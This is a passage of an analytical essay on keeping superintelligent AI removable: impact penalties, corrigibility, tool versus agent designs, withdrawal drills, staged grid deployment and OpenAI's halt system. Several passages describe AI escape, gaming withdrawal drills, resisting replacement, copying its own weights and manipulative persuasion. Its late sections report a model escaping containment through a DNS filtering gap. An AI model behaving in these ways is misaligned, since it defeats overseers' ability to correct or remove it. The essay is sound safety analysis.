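The loss is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 if something did, and η controls how fast the weight changes. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a full violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a step without any violation lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when about one step in ten is a full violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the number of steps grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations. Suppose the weight starts at zero, η = 0.1, and a weight of 1 is enough to make the AI always choose the default. The average loss could then exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 steps, but by only about 0.1 points after 10,000.

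They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. These are the averages from ten runs of one game:

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
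| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the AI lost no reward and committed about 40% fewer violations than it did without a penalty. At the strictest target, it lost about a quarter of its reward. The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

This largely solves the tuning problem for an AI that makes many small, correctable mistakes. But it finds the right weight by observing mistakes the AI has already made, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. If one error by a superintelligence could be irreversible, people can't wait for that error before raising the weight. The proof also assumes that the default action is always harmless. That is often true for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driving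 a car on a motorway would crash if it did nothing.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, treats low impact as a by-product of corrigibility. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, or "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). Potham and Harms (2025) later describe this goal as empowering a chosen person or group, the "principal", to guide and correct the AI. Harms expects obedience, openness, acceptance of shutdown and low impact to follow from this goal, so designers would not need a separate penalty to enforce each.

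Such an AI could have a very large impact if its principal asked for one. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a 2025 podcast debate that Shapira hosted and transcribed, Harms discussed the example of a principal who tells the AI to cure cancer and then shut down. The AI would have no reason to keep the death rate up, because it aims to serve a principal who wants that rate to fall. But it would avoid large effects that its principal could not follow, since these would make the AI harder for people to correct. It might pull its principal out of the path of a car, but it would not lock them in a tower to keep them safe.

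Harms also sketched a formula:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much more power the AI's behaviour gives people to get what they value through their own actions, compared with the AI doing nothing. Similarity is 1 if people's values stay as they would have been without the AI's influence, and falls towards 0 as the AI changes them. The formula multiplies the two, so an AI that scores 0.6 for empowerment but reduces similarity to 0.5 gets 0.30, while one that scores 0.4 for empowerment and keeps similarity at 0.9 gets 0.36. This penalises the AI for changing what people want, but not for other large effects, such as rebuilding a city at their request. Harms thought even this too strict, because it would discourage an AI from teaching anyone philosophy.

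The formula turned out to have a much worse fault. Harms measured power by subtracting how well things go in a comparison case, so an AI could raise its score by making that case terrible. Because the comparison case resembled ordinary life, in which people's actions match their values, an AI that maximised the formula would have reason to ruin the world. Harms now says the formula "failed catastrophically" but still thinks corrigibility is the best available goal.

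Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI research fellow who took the other side in the debate, agrees that corrigibility would be a good goal but doubts that Harms's method would achieve it. Harms hopes that an almost corrigible AI would report its own flaws and let people fix them one at a time. Gillen thinks such patching works poorly without a much deeper theory of AI minds. An engineer who hears an engine grinding knows roughly what stresses the parts are under and can tell whether a repair has worked, whereas someone who corrects an AI with extra training examples may only hide the fault. Harms largely accepted this point. Gillen also has more trouble than Harms seeing a simple core in corrigibility. Shapira, who read out some of Gillen's notes, added that there may be so many versions of corrigibility that an AI could not tell which one its designers meant.

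These are serious doubts about whether anyone could build such an AI. Harms shares many of them and thinks companies should not be trying to build a superintelligence at all. But these doubts don't imply that a corrigible AI must have low impact. If developers managed to build one, its principal could ask for large changes, including some that would make a whole society dependent on the AI. An AI that served only its principal might make even those changes.

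### Removable AIs that change a great deal

Suppose a superintelligence spends two years finding a drug that prevents dementia. Human chemists learn to make it, regulators test it, and the developers then switch the AI off. Twenty years later, the drug has prevented dementia in hundreds of millions of people, which has changed pension systems, families and the housing market. By Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the AI has had an enormous impact. Yet switching it off took away nothing people already had, so the AI meets the caution condition even at the strictest neutral level. If the drug proves harmful, doctors can stop prescribing it, but they can't undo the harm to people who have already taken it.

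An AI can also have very little impact and still be impossible to remove. For example, an AI could take over the floodgates of a large dam and keep the river within a few centimetres of where the staff used to keep it. Life in the valley would be almost the same as without the AI. But as with the power-grid AI, the trained staff would leave and nobody would replace them, so switching the AI off during a storm would flood the valley.

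A better impact measure might detect this. The number of trained dam operators could be one of Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of facts, though it would be a small change among many. Attainable utility preservation would probably miss it, because it tracks what the AI could achieve, not what people could achieve without the AI. Designers who want a removable AI therefore have to measure human capacity directly. Nayebi's design likewise treats the two properties separately, with one part preserving people's access to the off switch and another limiting side effects.

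The requirement comes close to demanding a low-impact AI only if every lasting change counts against removability. People would then have to be able to return the world to how it would be if they had never switched the AI on, which is the world R uses for comparison. The dementia drug would fail this test. Some temporary services, such as translating conversations, might pass if people could go back to human translators. But a service that does much good for many years is bound to cause lasting changes. If an AI sends ambulances to the right places, the people it saves will still be alive after its removal, and some of them will have had children.

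Few people who ask for removable AI want to reverse that. Even the Singapore report on AI agents, which recommends that operators be able to reverse an agent's actions, says this may not always be possible. If a lasting change counts against an AI only when it leaves people less able to correct later mistakes, the requirement would allow the dementia drug but not the loss of the dam's last trained operators.

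Someone would still have to decide which lasting changes to accept, and an impact measure could help. Arbital suggests that an AI could use one to list a plan's largest effects, in order of size, and ask its operators about each before it begins. The operators would judge which effects were good or bad, so the measure would not need to. But the measure would have to catch every large effect, and the operators would have to understand what they were approving.

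## Whether the requirement leaves only a tool

If operators must approve every large effect of a plan before the AI begins, they are already using it partly as an adviser. A stricter rule would limit a superintelligence to advice and narrow tasks, and leave everything else to people. That would make it a tool AI, which pursues no lasting goals of its own. It looks easy to remove, because people would still make the decisions. But they might give up much of what a superintelligence could do, and they could still come to depend on its advice.

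### Orders that come to an end

Yudkowsky's version keeps a single powerful AI but gives it only limited orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes what Bostrom calls a genie, an AI that follows a series of human instructions, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. "Paint this car pink" is such an instruction, but "make the world as pink as possible" is not, because more effort would always produce more pink.

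A task-directed AI can question its users before and during a task. Its designers need to describe a safe way to do one job, which is easier than describing everything people value. It also needs only enough power for that job, but such a limit is hard to build. Yudkowsky explains in *Limited AGI* that a general AI has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers can't make one strong and the other weak. According to Arbital, building a task-directed AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

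Giving an AI only short tasks does less to keep it removable than it seems to. Instead of telling the AI to keep the power grid running indefinitely, an operator could tell it each morning to balance the grid until midnight. The AI would finish every night and wait for the next order. But after twenty years, the engineers who could run the grid without it would be gone, and skipping a morning's order would be as hard as switching off a permanent controller.

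Giving orders also takes time. In the discussion below the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that a system needing a human for every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. People would want AI advice before deciding, and the AIs advising them would need human decisions too. If people consult three AIs for each decision, and each AI needs one human decision in turn, one decision becomes 40 after three rounds.

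Christiano would have the AI predict what people would say and ask them only occasionally. He expects its mistakes to be mostly harmless. Yudkowsky worries that a powerful AI would find a deadly plan that people would mistakenly approve. Even with perfect predictions, people would get less practice making decisions, and they would need that practice if they ever removed the AI.

### Many services instead of one agent

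In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether general intelligence has to belong to a single agent. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. Some of these systems develop new services. If a city wanted a service to predict landslides, they would interpret the request, suggest designs, ask questions, build and test the service, and monitor it in use. Together, the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could.

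Drexler's main example is translation. The best possible translator might know more history, psychology and chemistry than any human, but its job would still end when it produced the text. Training it for quality and efficiency would discourage it from spending effort on anything else. An AI can therefore have very broad knowledge without broad goals.

Drexler's model would also divide up the work of curing cancer. One system would simulate cells, another would design experiments and others would compare research proposals. People would decide what to fund and which trials to allow, as the law already requires. A single agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on.

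Separate services are easier to remove than one agent, because people can replace a faulty translation service and leave everything else running. Independent services can also check one another's work. But services that build other services are a weak point. Suppose one of them built 400 of the 500 systems a health service uses, and engineers then find that it has been inserting a hidden flaw. Switching off the builder would not repair the 400 systems, and the health service might not be able to operate without them.

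Drexler also acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that work together could start behaving like an agent without anyone intending it, and a comprehensive set of services would include building dangerous agents for anyone who asked.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre uses a different test, based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction bot is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but was narrow. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier than systems with one, and Aguirre wants nobody to build a system with high levels of all three.

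A superintelligence is general and intelligent by definition, so under this test it would have to be passive, like an oracle. Aguirre would go further and prevent superintelligence by limiting computing power, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ per second when it runs. People would use narrower systems, or combine several into a larger one whose workings they could follow. If a system acted on its own, its developers would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify that figure.

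Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by building AI tools and holding off on autonomous AI. He argues that society has barely begun to use the AI it has, and that some of the best scientific systems are small. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of GPT-4. Better tools could also help millions of scientists work faster. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if autonomous AI offers something tools can't, people can wait until it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit.

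"Almost everyone" excludes the people who would die during the delay. Cancer kills ten million people a year, so delaying a cure by five years would lead to up to 50 million deaths. Waiting would still save more lives on average if it avoided at least a 0.6% chance that superintelligence would kill all eight billion people alive. If the delay held back cures for nearly everything people die of, which is about 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would be nearly 4%. Many people who worry about superintelligence put the risk well above that, and many sceptics put it below.

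The three properties are hard to separate in practice. Aguirre notes that improving an AI in one of them tends to improve it in the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. For example, a user could ask an oracle what to do next, have a simple program carry out the answer, report the result to the oracle and repeat.

### Proofs that outlast the model

Mathematics shows how much people can get from an AI by asking it questions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with results on 372 open problems. It had given about 4,000 such problems to an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's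 *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions in special cases to another 27%. The full solutions make up 6% of the problems the model attempted. The paper estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

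Around 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

These proofs would remain useful even if OpenAI deleted the model tomorrow, because anyone with the Lean code and a powerful enough computer could check them again. Checking a proof can take a lot of memory, though. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and the mathematician who wrote the Xena article ran out of memory trying to check it. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

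People also need to understand what the computer has checked. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean might allow zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but it can't check whether a true statement is the one a mathematician meant. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture covers only a corollary, so it can't confirm the main result.

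If nobody could read the statements any more, people could do little with the proofs they still had. Some enthusiasts want AI to put all of mathematics into Lean as a legacy for future generations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathise, but warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. The fallback capacity that mathematics needs is fairly cheap because it consists mainly of trained mathematicians and computers.

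### Forecasts that people need every day

A hurricane model is about as simple a tool as an AI can be. It takes in measurements and returns a forecast, and people decide whom to warn.

Forecasting is an ongoing service because a forecast, unlike a proof, is useless once the storm has passed. Suppose an AI model gives a hurricane centre three days' warning of a storm, while older models give two. If the centre gave up the AI after a year, it would lose a day of warning. People could die as a result, but the forecasters would still have the older models and had managed with two days' warning before.

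Forecasters may not keep the ability to work without the AI. If it usually predicts a storm's path better than they do, overruling it will usually make the forecast worse, so they will have less reason to practise without it. Governments might then stop paying for the older models. Removing the AI would then leave the forecasting centre worse off than before it adopted AI, even though the AI had only answered questions.

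### What people can't easily get from a tool

Some tasks leave no time to ask a person. Drexler expects people to give AI direct control of missile defence and high-speed trading, because whoever waits for a human decision will lose. A narrow automatic system can often do such jobs, just as a circuit breaker cuts the current without asking anyone. People can approve and test its rules in advance. But they can't write rules for a danger nobody has foreseen, such as a new kind of cyberattack that spreads in seconds. If a superintelligence could only give advice, that advice, however good, might come too late to prevent the damage.

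Long projects are possible with a tool, but slower. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, the AI takes one minute per step, and a person takes ten minutes to review each one.

| | AI takes one minute a step | AI takes six seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Review after every 50 steps | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| Review after every step | 183 hours | 168 hours |

If a person reviews every step, making the AI ten times faster shortens the project by only 8%. The faster the AI becomes, the more of its speed people give up by checking everything.

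Current models can complete longer and longer tasks alone. The testing organisation METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the AI completes in half its attempts. On METR's original tests, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. A user who approved every step of a long task would lose much of the benefit of handing it over.

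Institutions make huge numbers of small decisions. A benefits office that handles ten million claims a year would need about 490 full-time officials if an AI recommended a decision on each claim and an official spent five minutes checking it. Letting the AI decide would save their salaries. But those officials could also take over if the AI were withdrawn, so part of their salaries pays for a fallback. They will be little use in that role if they approve every recommendation without reading it.

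### Where answers are hard to check

Tools may look better in mathematics than they would in other fields. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

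METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can train an AI on thousands of problems when a computer can mark the answers, but not when an answer takes years to prove right or wrong.

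For now, this gap reduces what people lose by confining AI. They lose little by refusing to let an AI set a country's research priorities if it would set them badly. A superintelligence would be better than people at open-ended work too, so they would lose more by confining it. Its answers would also be hardest to check in that kind of work. A mathematician can confirm a proof without knowing how the AI found it, but a minister can't confirm a thirty-year economic plan that way.

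Slower research also matters less when another step causes most of the delay. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the view that clinical trials, more than discovery, limit the supply of new drugs. If scientists with AI tools needed two years to design a drug and trials took another eight, an autonomous AI that designed it in two months would shorten the wait from ten years to just over eight. But Kapoor and colleagues also want faster ways of testing drugs. If trials took only two years, using tools instead of the autonomous AI would nearly double the wait, from a little over two years to four.

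### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. First, having a person approve each action is slow and expensive, so an owner who lets the AI act will beat a rival who doesn't. Second, an AI that can choose which data to study, which calculations to pursue and which experiments to run will learn more than one that passively receives information, so it will also give better answers.

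Events since 2016 have largely supported Branwen. Companies that sold chatbots a few years ago now sell agents, and the OpenAI model that solved the mathematics problems worked on its own between the question and the answer. But the mathematics example also suggests a limit to his second argument, because the model could choose its own calculations and still deliver only a proof. An AI can act like an agent inside a sealed computer while people use it as a tool, at least when it can learn what it needs by thinking. Chemistry and economics also require learning from the world, and an AI that chose its own experiments would need access to a laboratory.

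The economic argument is harder to answer. Drexler replies that people can keep the most important decisions, because strategy rarely depends on speed. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it allows for a very fast response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader in a hurry can choose from a short list. Drexler therefore expects senior officials to keep their authority. This is plausible for a president, but much less so for a claims officer or a warehouse manager, whose employers gain by removing them from decisions.

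### Advice can change the world too

A tool's answers can have effects as large and permanent as an agent's actions. If an oracle designs insects meant to wipe out malaria and people release them, the insects spread just as they would if an AI had released them itself. The human decision in between gives people a chance to stop, but only if they understand what they are approving. People who read an AI's message must understand it just as well if the message is exempt from an impact penalty.

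How developers train an adviser affects whether that human decision means much. Suppose an AI can recommend an excellent plan, worth 100 if people follow it, and describe it honestly. Half of its clients would follow it, so the average result is 50. It could instead recommend a flashier plan, worth 80, and describe it persuasively enough that 90% would follow it, for an average of 72. An AI trained to maximise the average result will choose the flashier plan (72 against 50), while one trained on what would happen if the client followed the advice will choose the honest plan (100 against 80). Drexler prefers the second kind of training, but warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

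Even honest advice can create dependence. A finance ministry might ask a superintelligence about every budget for twenty years and check the answers less each time. Ministers would still sign every decision and could ignore the AI. But if they switched it off, the ministry might have nobody who could write a budget. This AI accepts shutdown and only gives advice, but it fails the caution condition for the same reason as the AI that runs the power grid.

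### Which benefits survive

Whether a tool can provide a benefit and whether people can give up the AI afterwards are separate matters.

| Use of a superintelligence | How much a tool can provide | What people need in order to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Nearly everything | Mathematicians, and computers to check proofs |
| New drugs and materials | Most of it, more slowly | Chemists and factories that can make them |
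| Weather forecasts | Nearly everything | Older models, and forecasters who still practise |
| Advice to governments | Nearly everything | Officials who can work without it |
| Fast reactions to known dangers | Most of it, with narrow automatic systems | A tested backup |
| Fast reactions to new dangers | Little | Slower defences that limit the damage |
| Running a public service | Recommendations, with people deciding | Staff who can still handle cases |

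Confinement therefore preserves most of the value of research, especially where people can check the results. But it prevents fast responses to the unexpected and makes long projects and administration slower and more expensive. If people mainly want knowledge from a superintelligence, they could accept these limits and still have something transformative. They would lose far more if they mainly wanted it to run an economy better than they can.

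A strict removability requirement doesn't have to impose this confinement everywhere. An agent could discover the dementia drug by running its own experiments in a sealed laboratory, and people could then switch it off and keep the drug. A rule that allowed only tools would forbid this agent but allow a forecasting tool whose older rivals have closed, which is much harder to give up.

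## Bounded, staged and reversible deployment

People can let an AI agent act in the world without giving it full scope and authority at once. They can limit what it may do, let its authority expire, practise working without it, keep the means to undo its actions, and have a second system ready to take over. Staged deployment combines these measures to give an AI more scope or authority one step at a time. Each step has to test whether people can still manage without the AI, as well as how it performs, because they may be unable to give up an AI that performs perfectly.

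### Limits on scope

Limiting an AI's scope keeps its job small enough for people to take back. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists "least privilege", or giving an agent only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing AI agents. An AI that schedules surgery at a hospital, for example, would see the operating theatres and the surgeons' rotas but could not order drugs or hire staff. If the hospital removed it, managers would have one timetable to draw up by hand. But the limit also gives up whatever the AI could have gained by coordinating more. If surgeons often wait for drugs, an AI that can't order drugs can't fix the delay.

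The limit is also hard to keep. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes three ways a superintelligence could outgrow a bounded public role. Legislators may vote to expand the role because the system works well, and every vote would be democratic. A crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and people will tend to approve afterwards if it succeeds. The boundary may also be unclear, since a superintelligence can find links between its task and almost any other problem. In the hospital, the board might add staffing to the system's duties after a good year, the system might take over bed allocation during an epidemic, and it might start ordering drugs because operations depend on them.

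Rost pairs each route with a remedy: a constitution that is hard to amend, crisis rules that people write in advance, and an independent body to rule on boundaries. All three would have to withstand an AI that could argue, perhaps correctly, that people would benefit from giving it more authority.

### Authority that expires

An AI with open-ended authority stays in place until somebody proposes removing it and accepts the blame for whatever goes wrong. With an expiry date, the AI stops unless people renew its mandate. Rost compares this with the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because the dictator was only somewhat more capable than everyone else and lived among people who could punish him, neither of which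 would be true of a superintelligence.

The term has to end before people lose the ability to refuse renewal. In the earlier example of fading skills, people could remove the AI without harm for only five years, so a ten-year mandate would expire five years too late. A drawback of short terms is that a company will hesitate to build a factory around an AI that may be gone in two years, but that hesitation also limits dependence.

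Renewal easily becomes a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A government could guard against this by requiring a successful withdrawal test before each renewal. Officials who wanted to keep the AI would then have to show that they could manage without it.

### Practising withdrawal

In a withdrawal drill, people switch the AI off for a set time and do its work themselves. The drill shows whether their planned fallback works, and it gives them practice. Similarly, Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's own servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build a service that survives losing them. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

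If drills go well, running without the AI for three days a year forfeits less than 1% of its yearly benefit. Keeping enough trained people on the payroll for the rest of the year costs much more, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely removal is and how much harm this fallback would prevent. A drill can also cause the kind of accident it prepares for. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running in a power cut.

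A drill proves little if managers announce it a month ahead, choose a quiet week and let the AI leave detailed notes. Staff could pass it and still fail in an emergency, when they might be removing the AI because they no longer trust its notes. Some drills should therefore come without warning and without the AI's help. A superintelligence might guess the date anyway. It could then tidy up beforehand, so that people overrate their ability to manage without it, or leave things in disorder, so that they conclude they can't.

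### Undoing an agent's actions

The undo stack works best on records. If an AI wrongly cancels a thousand people's housing benefit on Monday, officials can restore every entry on Friday. But some landlords may have begun evictions by then, and repaying the tenants doesn't undo that. The AI may also have made 50,000 correct changes during the week, some of which build on the wrong ones. Restoring Monday's database would also erase the correct changes, so engineers need a record of which changes depend on which, and they have more to correct the longer a mistake goes unnoticed.

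Delay can prevent some of this harm. If each decision takes effect after 24 hours, and staff notice 90% of serious mistakes within that time, they can cancel those decisions before anyone suffers. Making every claimant wait an extra day may be tolerable for housing benefit, but a day's delay is useless for a power grid, where supply has to match demand from second to second.

A developer who published the weights of a superintelligence, the numbers that make up a trained AI, would lose the power to withdraw it, because anyone could keep a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that releasing a model's weights spreads the risks across borders irreversibly. The developer would also lose the power to withdraw the AI if it copied its own weights to outside computers.

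### A second system ready to take over

Most people depend on food shops but could manage if any one of them closed. A society could depend on AI in general and still remove any one AI, as long as another could do its work. Switching to another AI would keep far more of the benefit than going back to human staff. It would also make the threat of removal believable, because ministers are more likely to switch off an AI they suspect if essential services will keep running.

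The replacement must be able to do the whole job. If two suppliers each do half the work, each must be able to double its output, so society pays for twice the capacity it uses. With five equal suppliers, 25% spare capacity at each is enough for the other four to cover the loss of one. The suppliers also need common formats for data and instructions, or a replacement will need weeks to learn the job. Dividing the work in normal times is safer than leaving one system idle, because a system that has never done the work may have undiscovered faults.

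All of this assumes that the systems fail for different reasons. Suppose each has about a 5% chance a year of developing a fault so serious that people must remove it. The table gives the chance that people must remove every system in the same year.

| | Two systems | Three systems |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault is independent | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| A fifth of each system's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 1.2% | 1.0% |

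A third system reduces the chance to a twentieth of what it was if the faults are independent, but it barely helps if the systems share a flaw.

Superintelligences are likely to share flaws because developers use similar methods, train on much of the same text, buy chips from the same few companies, and sometimes train new models on the output of older ones. Two superintelligences might also share an interest in preventing people from replacing either of them. If a flaw affects every superintelligence, people need something else to fall back on, such as trained staff or older, simpler software. Having a second superintelligence makes them less likely to need this fallback, so they might settle for a modest one that keeps essential services running for a few months while engineers look for a repair.

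### A power grid, region by region

Imagine a country with ten equal grid regions that each use 5 gigawatts of power. An AI could forecast demand and direct the power stations more precisely than engineers can, which would save each region €100 million a year. Of this, €20 million would come from closing reserve power stations, because the AI needs less spare capacity than engineers do. (The figures are invented.)

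At first the AI only advises the engineers in one region. If its advice proves good, it takes over that region and the engineers stay on. Before it may have a second region, the country holds a timed withdrawal test:

1. An inspector disconnects the AI without warning. Automatic equipment at the power stations steadies the grid for the first few minutes, as it does today when a station fails.
2. Engineers take control within fifteen minutes.
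3. They run the region for three days with no more power cuts than it had before the AI. Three days cover several changes of shift, and the engineers must plan tomorrow's supply as well as balance today's.
4. On the second evening, the inspector takes a large power station out of service to see how they cope with an ordinary fault.

If the engineers fail, the AI gets no new region, and they take back more of the work until they can pass.

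The hardest part comes as the AI spreads to more regions. Without the AI, engineers need an extra 0.25 gigawatts of reserve in each region, and the country has kept 1 gigawatt of old reserve stations.

| Regions the AI runs | Extra reserve needed if it is withdrawn everywhere | Reserve available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 GW | 1 GW | Enough |
| 2 | 0.5 GW | 1 GW | Enough |
| 4 | 1 GW | 1 GW | Just enough |
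| 10 | 2.5 GW | 1 GW | 1.5 GW short |

Each test must withdraw the AI from every region it runs, because a fault in the AI could affect them all at once. If the AI ran all ten regions, a fault affecting all of them would force engineers to cut off some customers. Yet every region would pass if the inspector tested one at a time, because a single region needs only 0.25 gigawatts. Testing the regions together also exposes a shortage of staff, since a team of experts who travel to whichever region is holding a test can't be in ten places at once.

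Passing the test with four regions doesn't show that ten would be safe. The country has to provide the reserve and staff for ten before it extends the AI, then test again soon afterwards. If it keeps the reserve stations, the annual saving in each region falls from €100 million to €80 million. If staff and drills cost another €15 million per region, the country still saves €65 million per region, or €650 million a year across all ten. It could also stop at four regions, where the old reserve is enough, and save €260 million a year.

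Testing also takes time. A test on a mild day in May reveals little about a January evening, so each stage should include a winter. If the AI runs one region in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, the country gives up 23 region-years of savings, or about €1.5 billion, compared with letting it run all ten from the start.

The tests have to continue after the last extension. Cheap power may lead people to install electric heating, and if demand grows by 20%, the engineers will need 3 gigawatts of extra reserve instead of 2.5. The tests also can't show what would happen if the AI resisted. An AI that controls switches might damage transformers while it was being removed, and large ones can take more than a year to replace. Protective equipment that the AI can't override would limit the damage, but the country would have to install it before giving the AI control.

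### Exit plans in banking

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy when they buy computing services for a critical function. The strategy must cover the supplier failing or its service getting worse. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house, and test and review the plan. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. Before signing, the firm must also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace.

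The transition period would suit the removal of a superintelligence that had become too expensive, but it would be too slow for one that the bank suspected of sabotage. The law also calls for testing but doesn't require a live withdrawal, and a plan that works on paper may fail when staff try it.

One bank's plan to leave a supplier may work only if other banks don't leave at the same time. Suppose a supplier that serves 40% of the market fails, and its rivals can expand by a tenth. The rivals serve 60% of the market, so they can take on 6% more, which leaves 34% without a supplier. The law partly addresses this by having European regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly, but oversight doesn't create the missing capacity.

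### Stopping a laboratory's work

AI companies have begun to build halt systems for their own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When a monitor finds a problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

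An incident in September 2026 showed why a working stop matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups. Monitors detected the escape within fifteen minutes, but the automatic stop didn't run, and staff shut the job down two and a half hours later, according to 罗's *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (2026). If the monitors had triggered a stop that takes 35 seconds, the episode could have ended in about sixteen minutes.

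OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the 35-second halt and a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company said during the pause that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet.

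OpenAI also wants a form of staged approval. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

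These measures show that a company can stop its most advanced work for eleven days, which is much easier than withdrawing a service that society uses. Nobody outside OpenAI needed the training runs to finish, engineers can save a half-trained model and continue later, and the pause mostly affected the company that chose it. A hospital can't pause its patients' illnesses until treatment resumes. If an AI ran hospitals, stopping it would also mostly harm people other than those who made the decision, and they might have good reasons to object.

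A safe default for a laboratory can be dangerous elsewhere. Control Room stops model output if Control Room itself fails or somebody tampers with it. On the ten-region power grid, the same default would withdraw the superintelligence from the whole country without warning if the off switch broke. That would be acceptable only if the engineers could pass the withdrawal test at any moment. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

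An AI that sent 100 commands a second could send 3,500 in the 35 seconds before it stopped. Power stations would keep carrying them out unless engineers had a way to cancel them.

### Whether a restriction still works after the system improves

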